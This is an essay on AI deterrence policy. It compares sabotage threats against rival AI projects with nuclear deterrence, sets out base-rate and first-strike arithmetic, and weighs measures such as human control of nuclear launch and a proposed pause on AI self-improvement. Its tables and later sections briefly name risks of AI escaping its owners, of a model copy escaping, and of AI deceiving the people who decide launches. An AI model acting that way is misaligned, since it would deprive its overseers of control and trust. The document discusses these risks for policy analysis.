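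In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective and argue that AI doesn't clearly meet any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered them and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The table covers five of the disputed points.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
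|---|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch is unmistakable | Ability grows gradually, with no obvious point at which to act | Fully automated AI research could be the line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Visibility | States can usually see an attack coming | Hidden computers or better algorithms might go unnoticed | Large data centres are hard to conceal, and inspections could help |
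| Attribution | The victim knows whom to strike | An AI attack could imitate another country's methods | The fear of sabotage deters even if nobody knows who would do it |
| Reliable effect | Retaliation would almost certainly be devastating | Sabotage might fail or only cause a delay | Protecting a project against sabotage would use up time and money |
| Control | Warheads don't launch themselves | AI might escape its owners | Even a country's allies would have reason to oppose a reckless project |

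### Why nuclear deterrence is stronger

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. This answers the objection about attribution well, because a saboteur doesn't need to work out who attacked first. But it also means a state would have to attack a rival that hadn't yet attacked anyone.

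A country would often be unsure whether it needed to attack a rival's AI project. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that counting chips and data centres can be misleading. A country that stockpiles chips might only be expanding its cloud services, while better algorithms can produce an unexpected leap. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals.

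Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is really a bid for superintelligence, and analysts identify 90% of those but also flag 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A government that acted on every alarm would target the wrong project about two-thirds of the time.

Deterrence also needs a penalty that makes the action less attractive, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* explains. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a sabotaged country loses its AI project, which is about what it would lose by stopping voluntarily. It might therefore go ahead with the project if it had even a 20% chance of avoiding sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage could still slow the race and push developers towards less dangerous methods.

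*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows mathematically why the fear of ruin restrains a nuclear attacker more than it restrains a country racing to build AI. In its model, a nuclear first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than:

(I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth at least 910 to justify a strike with a 10% chance of success, and at least 10,000 to justify one with a 1% chance. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking very unattractive.

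In an AI race, a country that waits gets no such protection. If its rival builds a superintelligence and loses control of it, both countries are ruined. Waiting doesn't change that danger if the rival will go ahead regardless, but the rival might slow down if it felt less pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing encourages both sides to neglect safety, and that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

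MAIM could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Two of Rendall's co-authors warned in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

If threats of sabotage cut the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, they would save 8.2 million expected lives. If they also added one percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that killed 1 billion people, they would cause 10 million expected deaths. The threats might gain a few years, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for, but they look too unstable to rely on for longer.

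### Which measures help either way?

Some measures are useful whether or not superintelligence is near, while others depend heavily on that forecast.

| Measure | If AI stays near human level | If superintelligence is near |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every nuclear launch | Makes war by error or hacking less likely | Blocks one route to catastrophe, though an AI could still deceive the people |
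| Independent evaluators inside AI companies | Can find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Can also warn that AI is starting to do AI research without people |
| Legal liability for harm | Gives companies a reason to be careful | Does nothing after a catastrophe that leaves no courts |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | Brings little benefit and slows research | Gives people time to examine a model before it shapes its successors |
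| Threats to sabotage rival projects | Risk a war for little gain | Might slow a race or start a war |

Keeping nuclear launch under human control is the clearest example of a measure that helps either way. It requires no agreement about when superintelligence will arrive, and it guards against faulty software as well as hostile AI. Several nuclear powers have given assurances about it, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep their word in a race. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions, and a weaker state falling behind might be tempted to do the same.

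Better computer security also seems useful in every case, but it conflicts with MAIM. Barnett and Scher note that AI companies would need enough security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, but not so much that rival states could no longer watch and sabotage the companies' work. Few companies could keep their security within that range, and none would want to leave themselves open to sabotage.

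In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower gains in AI's abilities so that safety work could keep up. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly the access of employees, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and wider control of the pace of AI development. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own, because companies' incentives don't match the public's interest.

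The speed limit is the part that depends most on superintelligence being near. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Because the rule would restrict only this research, it wouldn't by itself stop a customer from misusing the model or a copy from escaping on the first day.

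Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain and are based on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic has volunteered to wait 14 days as an experiment. Lifland thinks continuing to do so would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

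In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Amodei's plan to wait 14 days per AI generation hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the plan is like slowing to 85. If AI went through six more generations before becoming uncontrollable, waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days.

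Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China, because making superintelligence safe could take many years. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If the gap is still that large, a two-month delay would use up a third of it, but a pause lasting years would be possible only if China paused too.
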